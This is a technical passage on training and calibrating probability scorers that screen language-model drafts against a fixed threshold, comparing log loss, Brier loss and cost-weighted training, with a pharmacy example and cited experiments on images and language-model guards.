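The choice of loss starts to matter when the model can't return the right average either. For example, suppose a scorer can return only 0.90 or 0.999 for a group of drafts with a q of 0.97. Brier loss favours 0.999 because it is closer. Log loss favours 0.90 because it heavily penalises a score of 0.999 on the 3 percent of drafts that turn out to be bad. With a threshold of 0.98, training with Brier loss would lead the system to show these drafts and lose an average of half a unit on each, while training with log loss would lead it to correctly refuse them. Both losses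 are strictly proper, so an unrestricted scorer would give the same answer with either.

The guarantee also covers only the population that supplied the training data. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used log loss to fine-tune a seven-billion-parameter language model to predict whether another model's answers were correct. The training questions came from HotpotQA and required combining facts from several paragraphs. The fine-tuned model's expected calibration error was 0.07 on new HotpotQA questions and averaged 0.24 on six other datasets. This measure groups answers by score and averages the gap between each group's mean score and its share of correct answers. A gap of 0.24 would make any threshold near 0.98 meaningless, despite the proper loss and the large model.

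### A proper loss is an average over thresholds

Since log loss and Brier loss can lead to different scorers, it helps to know what distinguishes them. The Bayes risk H(q) is the lowest expected loss attainable when the true probability is q. For a proper loss, that is the expected loss from reporting q itself:

- log loss: H(q) = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q)
- Brier loss: H(q) = q(1 − q)

Both are zero when the outcome is certain and largest at q = 0.5. Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Composite Binary Losses*, present a theorem of Savage's that recovers the whole loss from this curve. A loss is proper exactly when H is concave and

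L(p, q) = H(p) + (q − p) × H′(p).

On a graph of H, the right-hand side is the height at q of the tangent drawn at p. A tangent to a concave curve never passes below the curve, and the gap between them at q is the extra expected loss from reporting p instead of q. Conversely, according to *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009), every concave function on the interval is the Bayes risk of some proper loss, so there are infinitely many proper losses to choose from.

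The more sharply H bends near some value, the more it costs to misreport there. Savage, Schervish, and later Buja, Stuetzle and Shen turned this into a statement about decisions. Let ℓ_c be the cost of a show-or-refuse decision with threshold c. The system pays c if it shows an unacceptable draft and 1 − c if it refuses an acceptable one, which makes c the right threshold under the formula for τ. Then, provided perfect predictions cost nothing,

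ℓ(p, Y) = ∫ w(c) × ℓ_c(p, Y) dc, with w(c) = −H″(c),

where c runs from 0 to 1. A proper loss is thus the total cost that the scorer's reports would cause to many operators, each with a different threshold, with w(c) as the weight on the operators whose threshold is c.

We can check this for log loss, whose weight is w(c) = 1/(c(1 − c)). If the draft is unacceptable, every operator with a threshold c below p shows it and incurs a loss of c. The weighted total is the integral of c × 1/(c(1 − c)) = 1/(1 − c) from 0 to p, which is −log(1 − p), the log loss for an unacceptable draft.

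Log loss gives a weight of 4 to a threshold of 0.5, about 51 to 0.98 and about 1,001 to 0.999. Brier loss gives every threshold a weight of 2. (Reid and Williamson's table gives 1 because they halve the squared error.) Log loss therefore weights a pharmacy with a threshold of 0.98 about 13 times as heavily as an operator at 0.5, while Brier loss weights them equally. Neither loss accounts for how harmful errors are to each operator, but the choice between them determines which thresholds matter most when the scorer can't be accurate everywhere.

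A team could choose its own weighting of thresholds, with most of the weight between, say, 0.95 and 0.995. Reid and Williamson, citing Buja and colleagues, report that the loss remains strictly proper as long as every interval of thresholds has some weight. If all the weight is on 0.98, the loss is still proper, but it only measures whether the score is on the right side of 0.98.

Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUASn*, use the same construction to evaluate systems that either answer or abstain. They set the penalty for a wrong answer to 1 and average over the penalty for abstaining, γ, with weights proportional to γ^(n−1). All values of γ count equally when n = 1, but when n = 0, a γ of 0.02 (a threshold of 0.98) counts 25 times as much as a γ of 0.5. They recommend n = 0 when accepting a wrong answer would have severe consequences.

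### Log loss or Brier loss

Gans argues that log loss should produce more informative scores than Brier loss. In his model, separating drafts more finely takes data, capacity and computing time, and training continues only as long as the reduction in expected loss is worth those resources. The reduction depends on the curvature of H, which is 1/(q(1 − q)) for log loss, always at least 4, and 2 for Brier loss. The log-loss scorer's probabilities should therefore be more widely spread around the same base rate, which makes them at least as good for any decision. The proof assumes that a given separation of drafts takes the same resources under either loss, and that one of the two scorers is more informative than the other, which isn't true of every pair.

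Suppose the scorer for the 10,000 drafts has only enough capacity to learn one of two distinctions. It can separate the 2,000 drafts at 0.99 from the 700 at 0.90, or the 200 at 0.50 from the 100 at 0.10. It gives every draft in the other pair of groups that pair's average score.

| Distinction lost | Increase in total log loss | Increase in total Brier loss | Fall in payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 from 0.90 | 55.0 | 4.2 | 1,000 |
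| 0.50 from 0.10 | 26.0 | 10.7 | 0 |

Log loss favours keeping the distinction the pharmacy needs, between 0.99 and 0.90, while Brier loss favours keeping a distinction between two groups that the pharmacy refuses anyway. An operator with a threshold of 0.3 would prefer Brier loss, because it would accept outputs at both 0.99 and 0.90.

Multiplying a loss by a constant multiplies its whole column, so this ordering doesn't depend on the scale, but Gans's broader claim does. If the team multiplies Brier loss by 10, the Brier weight becomes 20, which exceeds the log loss weight for every threshold between about 0.05 and 0.95. Neither loss then has the greater curvature everywhere, so the theorem doesn't apply. Gans acknowledges this and says that the scale also interacts with learning rates, early stopping and regularisation. His result therefore compares the two losses at their conventional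 scales with everything else fixed, but a team would rarely tune them that way.

Rescaling the losses does not remove all of the asymmetry. *On the Universality of the Logistic Loss Function* (2018) proves that, for any smooth, convex proper loss, a large enough multiple of log loss has more weight at every threshold. No multiple of Brier loss has more weight than log loss at every threshold, because the weight of log loss grows without limit near 0 and 1.

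The small amount of evidence from language models doesn't favour either loss. Damani and colleagues trained the same classifier with each of them:

| Calibration error | Log loss | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on HotpotQA | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Trained on HotpotQA, tested on other datasets | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Trained and tested on mathematics | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Trained on mathematics, tested on other datasets | 0.33 | 0.27 |

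The AUC differed by at most 0.02 in each row. But AUC measures performance over all scores, and the theory predicts the largest differences at extreme thresholds.

Gans proposes a test that a team can run on its own data. The team calibrates both scorers, then computes each one's average of max(0, score − k) at many cutoffs k. If one scorer is more informative, its curve should be at least as high as the other's at every cutoff. If the curves cross repeatedly, his mechanism doesn't describe the case. The pharmacy's payoff from a draft is 50 × max(0, q − 0.98), so its average payoff per draft is 50 times the height of the curve at k = 0.98.

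Label errors are the main reason to hesitate over log loss. Suppose the scorer computes a raw number z and turns it into p with the logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The slope of log loss in z is p − Y, and the slope of Brier loss is 2(p − Y)p(1 − p). If the scorer returns 0.999 for a draft labelled unacceptable, the slopes are 0.999 and 0.002, so log loss forces a large correction and Brier loss almost none. The team wants a large correction when the label is right and the scorer is badly wrong, but log loss forces the same correction when the label is wrong. Switching to Brier loss wouldn't fully solve this, because Reid and Williamson prove that no convex proper loss is robust to label noise.

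For a high threshold, log loss on carefully checked labels seems the better default. If nobody can check the labels, it is worth training with both losses and comparing payoffs on a sample labelled by experts.

### Heads, verdict words and stated confidence

The simplest way to produce p is a classification head, a small layer that takes the model's final internal state and returns z. Performance depends heavily on how much of the model is trained along with the head. When Damani and colleagues trained only a linear layer on the answering model's frozen states, the AUC on HotpotQA was 0.55, barely better than chance, compared with 0.66 for the fully fine-tuned classifier.

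A guard model that writes "safe" or "unsafe" needs no new layer. Its normalised score is already a logistic function of the gap between two logits, so applying log loss to that score is the same as training a head. Ordinary fine-tuning on the verdict word does nearly the same thing. Let m be the total probability that the model gives to the two words together. It writes "safe" with probability m × p, so the loss on a safe example is

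−log(m × p) = −log p − log m.

The −log p term is log loss on the normalised score. The −log m term only moves probability from other words to the two verdicts, regardless of which verdict is correct. A guard fine-tuned on one-word verdicts was therefore trained with a strictly proper loss, and any overconfidence must come from the finite data, the labels or a change of population.

Training on an explanation as well as a verdict weakens the reward for true probabilities. If the loss is an average over 200 words and one of them is the verdict, the log loss on p gets a weight of 1/200. When the explanation comes first, the verdict's probability is also conditional on that explanation, which may already imply the verdict. Damani and colleagues saw this effect with answers on HotpotQA. After a model had reasoned to an answer, the average probability of the answer's tokens had a calibration error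 of 0.36, although it separated right from wrong answers better than any other method they tested there. Na's reasoning guard, whose scores were almost all zero or one, may have had the same problem.

A third option is to have the model write its confidence as a number. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, train a model to answer a question and then add, for example, "Confidence: 80%". They take the model's probability t_i for each number i from 0 to 100 and minimise

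Σ t_i × (Y − i/100)².

This is the expected Brier loss of the number the model would write. The loss is linear in the t_i, so its minimum puts all the probability on the number closest to q. That number is the calibrated score, and the t_i are not probabilities of acceptability. With only two possible words, standing for 0 and 1, the formula reduces to the absolute error of t_1, so a team that used this loss for a safe/unsafe guard would train it to return only zeros and ones.

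Li and colleagues fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on HotpotQA, using 2,000 examples and about four minutes of training. Averaged over five datasets, the calibration error fell from 0.28 to 0.11 for Llama, from 0.44 to 0.19 for Ministral and from 0.38 to 0.29 for Qwen. They trained Ministral and Qwen on a scale from 0 to 9, which is too coarse for the pharmacy because any draft with a q above about 0.94 rounds to 9. Whole percentages would also be too coarse to express a threshold of 0.999.

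In the paper's most relevant test for an acceptability scorer, the trained Llama model judged answers written by GPT-4o. Its calibration error averaged 0.10, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence. But its AUC was only 0.63, so its scores separated good answers from bad rather poorly.

Li and colleagues also compared stated confidence with a linear head on the same Llama model. Stated confidence had an average calibration error of 0.11. The head's error was 0.20 when it was initialised randomly and 0.13 when it was initialised with the model's own output weights. But they trained only the head's own layer, while ConfTuner also adjusted weights inside the model, so the comparison doesn't show that stated confidence is better than a head on a fully fine-tuned model.

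Damani and colleagues use reinforcement learning, in which a model produces whole responses and training favours those with a high reward. The model reasons, answers, analyses its own uncertainty and states a confidence p. With Y = 1 for a correct answer, the reward is

Y − (p − Y)².

If an answer has probability q of being correct, the model maximizes its expected reward by reporting a confidence of q, and the expected reward is then q − q(1 − q) = q². Because q² rises with q, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct.

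If log loss replaced the Brier term, the model would get more reward for a deliberately wrong answer whenever its best answer had less than about a 65 percent chance of being correct. The expected reward would become q − H(q), which is about −0.19 for an answer with an even chance of being right. An answer that is certain to be wrong, with a stated confidence of zero, would get 0. Damani and colleagues therefore require a bounded loss. A separate scorer can safely use log loss because it can't change the draft it judges.

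After training on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, the model had an accuracy of 62.1 percent and a calibration error of 0.03, compared with 63.0 percent and 0.37 for a model rewarded only for correct answers. On other datasets its calibration error rose to 0.21, slightly better than the separate log-loss classifier's 0.24. Most of the gain on HotpotQA came from the reward, since the error was still only 0.09 when the trained model skipped the written analysis. Skipping it also shortened the average response from 249 tokens to 113.

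For screening drafts in a live system, a head or a pair of verdict words is usually better because it needs no written reasoning and isn't limited to whole percentages. Stated confidence makes more sense when a team is already training the model that writes the answers. Both sets of experiments measured whether answers were correct, and it isn't clear that the results carry over to judgments of safety.

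### Why pairwise scores have no zero

Many teams already have a reward model trained on comparisons and want to use it as a scorer. Bradley–Terry training minimises log loss on the raters' choices, which is a strictly proper loss, but it trains the model to predict the probability that raters prefer one output to another. That probability depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of a prompt's rewards doesn't change it, and even unlimited comparisons wouldn't reveal the constant. The constant depends on the model's starting weights, its regularisation and what it happens to generalise from other prompts.

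The offset is harmless when the system only ranks drafts for one prompt, because it cancels, but it doesn't cancel when the system applies one threshold to drafts for different prompts. Suppose the log-odds that a draft is acceptable equal its reward minus the offset. When the offset is 0, a reward of 3.89 means q is 0.98. For a prompt with an offset of 2, the same reward means q is only 0.87, and showing the draft would lose the pharmacy more than 5 units on average.

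Labels on individual drafts can correct the reward model's offset, but only if they cover enough prompts to show how the offset varies between them. Fitting one curve from reward to acceptability on a few hundred labelled drafts corrects the average offset but not the differences between prompts. A safer way is to start from the reward model's weights, attach a new head and fine-tune it with log loss on acceptable/unacceptable labels for many prompts.

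Another way to set a zero for each prompt is to have raters compare every draft with a standard refusal. If a draft scores higher than the refusal, raters would probably prefer to see the draft. But raters making that choice weigh the harm of a bad answer against the nuisance of a refusal, so the score includes their weighting. A pharmacy that takes a wrong dose more seriously than the raters do can't remove their weighting from the score afterwards.

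## Decide whether the costs of errors belong in the training loss

The pharmacy can make its assistant cautious in two ways. It can train the scorer with log loss and refuse every draft that scores below 0.98. Or it can count mistakes on unacceptable drafts 49 times as heavily during training and keep the default threshold of 0.5. Both would lead to the same decisions if the scorer learned perfectly, but real scorers don't, and the loss affects which distinctions between drafts they learn.

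### Weights and thresholds can do the same job

The usual form of cost-weighted training is class-weighted cross-entropy. The loss is −w₁ log p for an acceptable draft and −w₀ log(1 − p) for an unacceptable one. For a draft with a true probability q, the expected loss is

−w₁q log p − w₀(1 − q) log(1 − p).

This is log loss with w₁q in place of q and w₀(1 − q) in place of 1 − q, so the best report is the first as a share of the two:

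s = w₁q / (w₁q + w₀(1 − q)).

Caplin and colleagues prove in their 2022 paper on class weights that the formula is the same for any differentiable, strictly proper loss, so weighting Brier loss would move the scores in the same way.

The score s equals one half when w₁q = w₀(1 − q), so q = w₀/(w₀ + w₁). If the team sets w₀ to the cost of showing a bad draft and w₁ to the cost of refusing a good one, this value of q is the threshold τ. With w₀ = 49 and w₁ = 1, a draft with a q of 0.98 scores exactly 0.5, one with a q of 0.999 scores 0.95, and one with a q of 0.90 scores 0.16.

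Like oversampling bad drafts, weighting subtracts a constant from the log-odds. The constant is log(w₀/w₁), which for the pharmacy is log 49, about 3.89. The ranking of drafts stays the same, and adding 3.89 to the log-odds recovers q. If the team trains with the 49:1 weights and also sets the threshold at 0.98, it mistakenly applies the costs twice. A draft then needs a q of about 0.9996 to pass, and the system refuses all 10,000 drafts in the earlier example.

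Caplin and colleagues tested the recovery formula on a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, trained with loss weights as uneven as 99 to 1. The raw scores were badly miscalibrated, but the corrected scores closely matched the pneumonia rate in each tenth of the images. Each score was an average over 80 trained networks, which probably helped, because single networks are often overconfident. A team with only one scorer should check the corrected scores against labelled drafts.

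Cost weights move the minimum of the loss away from the true probability in the full population, whereas weights that correct for uneven sampling move it towards that probability. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026), for example, fits its detector to a sample that contains different fractions of the safe and unsafe inputs, then weights each group back to its true size.

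### How costly learning could favour separation

Gans argues that the equivalence breaks down because learning isn't free. He puts the data, capacity and computing time it takes, along with the penalties from regularisation, into one cost, C(Q), where Q is the distribution of calibrated scores that the scorer ends up with. He then makes four assumptions:

1. Training arrives at the Q that minimises E[H(Q)] + C(Q), the average Bayes risk plus the cost of learning. The mean of Q is always the base rate.
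2. More informative scores never cost less to learn.
3. Weighting makes information less valuable to the training process. Formally, if H_w is the Bayes risk of the weighted loss and H that of log loss, H_w − H is convex. H_w then bends less than H at every q, so spreading the scores out reduces the weighted loss by less.
4. One of the two trained scorers is more informative than the other, in the sense that its scores are a more spread-out version of the other's with the same mean.

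The proof takes only a few lines. Let Q₀ be the result of training with log loss and Q₁ the result of training with the weighted loss. Each is the best choice under its own loss:

E[H(Q₀)] + C(Q₀) ≤ E[H(Q₁)] + C(Q₁)

E[H_w(Q₁)] + C(Q₁) ≤ E[H_w(Q₀)] + C(Q₀)

Adding the two lines cancels the learning costs and leaves

E[(H_w − H)(Q₁)] ≤ E[(H_w − H)(Q₀)].

By the third assumption H_w − H is convex, and a convex function has a higher average over scores that are more spread out. Q₁ therefore can't be the more spread-out of the two. By the fourth assumption one of them has to be, so it is Q₀, and weighting has drawn the scores in towards the base rate. (The second assumption plays no part in this. Gans uses it only to show that the weighted scorer also has a lower learning cost.)

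Suppose log loss produces a scorer that gives half the drafts 0.95 and half 0.99. The pharmacy shows only the second half and gains 0.5 units on each of those drafts, which averages 0.25 over all drafts. Suppose weighted training instead produces scores of 0.965 and 0.975 after the team undoes the weights. The mean is still 0.97, but neither group reaches the 0.98 threshold, so the pharmacy refuses every draft and gains nothing. Lowering the threshold to 0.975 doesn't help, because the pharmacy would lose an average of 0.25 units on each draft it showed. The weighted scorer gives the same score to good and bad drafts, so no threshold can separate them.

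The argument doesn't depend on the pharmacy's payoffs, because less informative scores can't help anyone who acts on them optimally. Gans concludes that separation is at least as good for every expected-utility decision, including the decision whose error costs the team built into the weights. If learning takes no resources, the two designs are equally good.

He also doubts weights for a more practical reason. Regularisation pulls scores towards the middle, and its strength doesn't change in step with the class weights, so a weighted scorer's cutoff can drift from the intended one. But shrinkage can also hurt a separated scorer. If regularisation shrinks every log-odds value by 10 percent towards zero, a weighted scorer's cutoff of one half doesn't move, because one half corresponds to log-odds of zero. An unweighted scorer with a threshold of 0.98 would start refusing drafts with a q between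 0.98 and 0.987. Recalibration corrects that shift, but it can't restore distinctions the scorer never learned.

### The condition fails for the pharmacy's weights

The third assumption is the one to test, since it is a claim about the loss itself. Gans shows that the curvature of the weighted loss equals that of log loss multiplied by

ρ(q) = w₀w₁ / ((1 − q)w₀ + qw₁).

The assumption holds if ρ is at most 1 for every q, which requires both weights to be at most 1. Weights of 49 and 1 don't meet this requirement. Weights are usually scaled to average 1, which gives 1.96 for unacceptable drafts and 0.04 for acceptable ones, so the larger weight is still too high. Setting the larger weight to 1 and the smaller to about 0.02 keeps the 49:1 ratio without either weight exceeding 1.

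| True q | ρ with weights 1.96 and 0.04 | ρ with weights 1 and 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| 0.99 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 0.999 | 1.87 | 0.95 |

With weights that average one, ρ is below 1 for every draft the pharmacy should refuse and above 1 for every draft it should show. For any cost ratio, weights scaled this way make ρ equal to 1 exactly at τ. Compared with the unweighted loss, the weighted loss rewards a scorer less for separating a q of 0.10 from a q of 0.50, and more for separating 0.99 from 0.999. So neither scorer has to be more informative than the other, and the theorem doesn't apply. Gans acknowledges that embedding the costs can in principle increase informativeness when a weight is above 1.

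The second column of ρ satisfies the condition only because dividing both weights by 1.96 shrinks the whole loss. Halving ordinary log loss would also satisfy it, though that is unrelated to the costs of errors. The comparison of log loss with Brier loss depends on scale in the same way. Many optimisers also cancel most of the effect of rescaling. Adam, for example, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so rescaling the loss changes little unless there is a separate penalty that isn't rescaled with it.

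There is a more direct way to see what the weights do. Let r be the scorer's estimate of q after the team has undone the weights, and let z be its log-odds. With log loss, the slope in z is r − Y. With the weighted loss it is

ρ(r) × (r − Y).

Weighted training multiplies each log-loss correction by a factor that depends on the current score. With weights of 1.96 and 0.04, a draft scored 0.5 gets 8 percent of the log-loss correction, and a draft scored 0.999 gets 187 percent. A wrong label at a high score therefore does even more damage than under log loss.

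The expected weighted loss is lowest only at s, and each s corresponds to exactly one r, so as a function of r the expected loss is lowest only at r = q. Weighted training followed by inversion is therefore training with another strictly proper loss. In the terms of the previous section, this loss puts a weight of ρ(c)/(c(1 − c)) on operators with threshold c. The weight is 0.3 at a threshold of 0.5, 51 at 0.98 and about 1,870 at 0.999, compared with 4, 51 and 1,001 for log loss.

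Gans calls a loss preference-free if it is strictly proper, and the weighted loss with inverted scores meets that definition, which weakens the contrast between "preference-free" and "preference-embedded" training. Once the team inverts the scores, choosing between weighted and unweighted training is the same kind of choice as choosing between log loss and Brier loss. The important difference is where each loss curves most sharply, regardless of why the team chose it.

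### Experiments on X-rays and photographs

The best evidence for keeping error costs out of the training loss is experimental. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers with and without cost weights in the loss, then compared them on the weighted loss, which should favour the classifier trained on it.

They used 91,324 chest X-rays, each labelled with one of fourteen diseases or "no finding". They trained a 121-layer network for 40 passes through the data, giving one disease 99 times the weight of any other class. They then trained the same network without class weights, multiplied its predicted probabilities by those weights afterwards, and rescaled the results to sum to one. They repeated each procedure five times. In a second set of experiments, they fine-tuned a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs,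 giving the extra weight to the class that was hardest to recognise.

Classification utility in the table is the payoff from the final decisions, where a correct answer on the emphasised class counts 99 times as much as any other correct answer. Lower loss and higher utility are better.

| Emphasised class | Weighted loss: weighted training | Weighted loss: later adjustment | Utility: weighted training | Utility: later adjustment |
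|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Adjusting after training gave a lower mean loss than weighted training in every case, by 1.4 percent for infiltration and 27 percent for cats. In every case except infiltration, its worst run also beat the best run of weighted training. A further X-ray experiment, with each class weighted by the inverse of its frequency, gave a similar result (0.723 against 0.696).

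The gains in utility were smaller, and for two of the diseases there were none. Autor and colleagues expected this, because a better probability changes a decision only if it changes which class ranks first. But the pharmacy cares about its payoff, and the evidence for an improvement there is much weaker. The figures are also the best that each run reached on the test images at any point in training. This helped both procedures, so the comparison is probably fair, but the absolute numbers are somewhat optimistic.

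Autor and colleagues explain the result by noting that a loss determines both how a classifier should turn what it has learned into scores and how much further learning lowers the loss. Weighting errors by their costs sets the first correctly but can reduce the second. In the extreme case, a loss that counts only unacceptable drafts is lowest when the scorer calls every draft unacceptable, which requires no learning.

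Gans gives a similar explanation and presents his theorem as an account of these results. But the weights in the experiments don't meet his condition. On CIFAR-10 they summed to ten, the number of classes, so the weight on cats was about 9.2 and the weight on each other class was about 0.09. His main proof also covers only two classes. The experiments therefore suggest that separation can work better even outside the theorem's conditions, but they can't confirm the theorem.

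Sampling noise could account for much of the difference. Pneumonia made up 0.3 percent of the 64,000 training images, or roughly 190. With those images weighted 99 to 1, the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², gives about 3,500. A scorer that learns mostly from 190 images will tend to fit their peculiarities. Autor and colleagues reject a related statistical explanation, partly because unweighted training did worse than weighted training when they left its predictions unadjusted. This objection isn't convincing, because the weighted loss rewards predictions of s, and unadjusted predictions estimate q. Unadjusted predictions would therefore do worse even if they contained more information. Both explanations favour adjusting predictions after training when the heavily weighted class is rare.

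An acceptability scorer has only two classes, so another study is more relevant. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025), in *Modeling Machine Learning*, trained a network to answer only whether an X-ray showed pneumonia, giving pneumonia 70, 90 or 99 percent of the total weight. They ran the training 400 times for each weight and found that a lower weight on pneumonia during training always gave better results. This would not happen if a network simply chose the best solution within a fixed capacity, because training on a given loss would then always produce the lowest value of that loss. The pattern was consistent with a model that assigns higher costs to some kinds of learning than to others, which supports the first of the theorem's four assumptions. However, they inferred the costs from the results, and many different cost functions could fit.

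The effect in the two-class task was also small. Autor and colleagues, citing an earlier version of the work, call it statistically significant but economically small, and suggest that weighting does more damage as the number of classes grows. If they are right, the pharmacy should expect less benefit from separation than the results for cats and maple trees imply.

All of these experiments used images, and recent work on language-model guards offers only indirect evidence. *ProbGuard* (2026) trains a scorer to predict, from a partly written response, the probability that the finished response will be unsafe. It estimates the true probability by sampling continuations and then uses plain log loss. This is the separated design, but the results don't show how a weighted loss would have performed. Mishra and colleagues had difficulty with plain fine-tuning on data in which few replies were harmful,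 but that doesn't establish that weighting would help. On such data, a scorer can look poor at a threshold of one half even if it has learned a lot, so a fair comparison has to adjust the threshold as well.

An unweighted loss doesn't make the raw scores safe to use either. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) finds that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, two of the most accurate guards it tested, had less reliable confidence scores than their accuracy would suggest. The best-calibrated guard, LLaDA-Guard, still had an average calibration error of 0.0875. The pharmacy's threshold is only 0.02 below certainty, so an error of that size near the threshold would cancel the advantage of keeping costs out of the training loss.

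### When a loss aimed at one threshold can do better

Putting the costs of errors in the training loss makes the most sense when the scorer is too small to learn everything and the threshold will never change.

In this example, the earlier scorer can still learn only one of two distinctions, but there are three times as many drafts at 0.50 and 0.10 as before. The weighted loss has weights of 1.96 and 0.04.

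| Distinction lost | Drafts affected | Increase in total log loss | Increase in total weighted loss | Fall in payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 from 0.90 | 2,700 | 55.0 | 40.0 | 1,000 |
| 0.50 from 0.10 | 900 | 78.0 | 4.5 | 0 |

Log loss now favours learning to separate 0.50 from 0.10, although the pharmacy refuses both groups. The weighted loss strongly favours the distinction the pharmacy needs, which earns 1,000 more. Scaling the weights down to meet the theorem's curvature condition doesn't change this, because it shrinks both weighted figures equally. The theorem still doesn't apply, because its fourth assumption fails. A scorer that has learned one of these distinctions isn't a more spread-out version of one that has learned the other. Gans says such cases can arise when learning is limited in several ways at once, which seems likely for a language model that has to recognise wrong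 doses, rude replies and jailbreaks.

Decision-focused learning takes this idea further. It trains a predictor on the quality of the decisions that follow from its predictions, and accurate probabilities are no longer a goal in themselves. Researchers also call it "predict-and-optimise", as opposed to "predict-then-optimise", which is the separated design. The obstacle is that a payoff changes only when a score crosses the threshold, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent has nothing to follow. One common remedy is to smooth the decision. Let a be the probability that the system shows the draft, and let a rise gradually with the scorer's output. An acceptable draft then has a loss of −a and an unacceptable one a loss of 49a, so the expected loss is

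a(49 − 50q).

This is linear in a, like the expected absolute error. The best value of a is 1 when q is above 0.98 and 0 when q is below. Training uses all of the scorer's capacity to learn that one boundary, which is appropriate if the boundary is permanent.

The drawback is that a change in costs can require retraining. Suppose the pharmacy raises its estimate of the damage from an unacceptable answer to 199 after a regulator's warning, which moves the threshold to 0.995. In the original example with 10,000 drafts, a calibrated scorer lets the pharmacy keep showing the 7,000 drafts at 0.999 and start refusing the 2,000 at 0.99, for a payoff of 5,600. A decision-focused scorer has given both groups an a of 1, because both were worth showing at the old costs. The pharmacy can show all 9,000, for a payoff of 3,600, or retrain the scorer.

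MetaCost, an older method that Domingos published in 1999, has the same limitation. It first estimates the probabilities, then relabels each training example with the decision that has the lowest expected cost and trains a final classifier on the new labels. As Autor and colleagues point out, any change in the costs means retraining. Class weights are easier to change later, because the team can undo them and apply a new threshold, but the scorer will still have learned most about the region that the old weights emphasised.

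Earlier research suggests that it often makes little difference whether costs are included in training or in the decision. Elkan conjectured in 2001 that performance would be similar either way. Autor and colleagues also cite a comparison of cost-sensitive methods by Vanderschueren and colleagues (2022), who concluded that including the costs at all matters more than the stage at which they are included.

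Log loss with a separate threshold is the better default for an acceptability scorer, mainly because policies change and moving a threshold is much easier than retraining. The argument from better learning is weaker, since the theorem's condition fails for typical weights and the gains in decisions were small. A team with a small scorer and a stable cost ratio has good reason to try weights as well. It should train the scorer several times with weights and several times without, correct the weighted scores for the effect of the weights, and recalibrate both versions on the same labelled drafts. It can then compare their payoffs at the same threshold on drafts not used for training or recalibration.

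The comparison needs a lot of labels because only drafts on which the two scorers disagree affect the difference. Suppose there are 300 of these, all with a q near 0.98. Showing a draft adds 1 to the total if it is acceptable and subtracts 49 if it isn't, which gives a standard deviation of 7 per draft and about 120 for the total. One scorer's total would have to be around 240 higher than the other's before the team could be reasonably confident that the difference wasn't luck, and five bad drafts are enough to produce a gap that large.

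### When people find probabilities hard to use

So far we have assumed that software applies the threshold, which only requires comparing two numbers. In some systems, a person reads the score and decides. In a study Gans cites, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) told radiologists that an AI system's probabilities were well calibrated. Many still overrode confident predictions with less accurate judgments of their own.

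He therefore adds a penalty for attention to the model. The person can ignore the tool and act on the base rate, or use it and incur a penalty of λ for each unit of information in its scores. The amount of information is I = H(μ) − E[H(Q)], where μ is the base rate and H is the Bayes risk of log loss. I is the average reduction in uncertainty about whether a draft is acceptable, measured in nats if the logarithms are natural. If the person uses the tool, the net benefit is the average payoff minus λ × I.

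A weighted scorer whose scores are drawn in contains less information, so it has a lower payoff but takes less effort to read. If the person would use either tool, the weighted one is better when

λ > (payoff lost) / (information saved).

If the simpler tool offers more payoff per unit of information, there is also a range of prices at which the person would use its scores but ignore the detailed ones. Gans calls this a reversal because preference-embedded training now does better.

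Suppose a member of the pharmacy's staff reads the scores for the 10,000 drafts. The scores contain 0.074 nats per draft and are worth 0.765 per draft, so the employee stops using them when the price exceeds 10.4 per nat. A simpler scorer that merges the drafts at 0.99 and 0.90 lowers the payoff by 0.1 and saves only 0.0055 nats per draft. It beats the detailed scorer only at prices above 18 per nat, when the employee would already have stopped using both. Merging the drafts at 0.50 and 0.10 does not reduce the payoff, because the pharmacy refuses both groups, so it is an improvement at any positive price. Whether simplification helps therefore depends on which distinctions it removes, and class weights give the team only indirect control over that.

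The reversal also requires that nobody can simplify the scores after training, an assumption Gans states. He notes that a designer who can change the display may get the same saving without giving up any information in training. The pharmacy could keep a scorer trained with log loss and show staff only "send" or "hold", depending on which side of 0.98 the draft's score falls. That display preserves the full payoff of 0.765 and contains 0.055 nats of information, about a quarter less than the five scores. The exact probabilities would still be available to the software and to anyone who later needs to change the threshold.

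## Measure and repair calibration

The pharmacy should check its scorer's probabilities before comparing them with 0.98. It should use drafts that were not used in training and that have the same kind of label the scorer learned to predict. A team that also plans to correct the scores needs two such sets, one to fit the correction and one to test it.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

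The team sorts the held-out drafts into bins by score, then calculates each bin's average score and the share of its drafts that are acceptable. A reliability diagram plots that share against the average score. If the scorer is calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean that fewer drafts are acceptable than the scores imply.

The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

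ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |ȳ_b − s̄_b|.

Here n_b of the N drafts fall in bin b, ȳ_b is the share of them that are acceptable, and s̄_b is their average score.

The ECE depends on the bins. Suppose 1,000 drafts score 0.97 but 99 percent of them are acceptable, and another 1,000 score 0.99 but only 97 percent are acceptable. With ten bins of equal width, all 2,000 drafts fall in the top bin. Its average score and its acceptable share are both 0.98, so the ECE is zero. But with a threshold of 0.98, the pharmacy refuses the first group, which would have earned 500, and shows the second, which loses 500.

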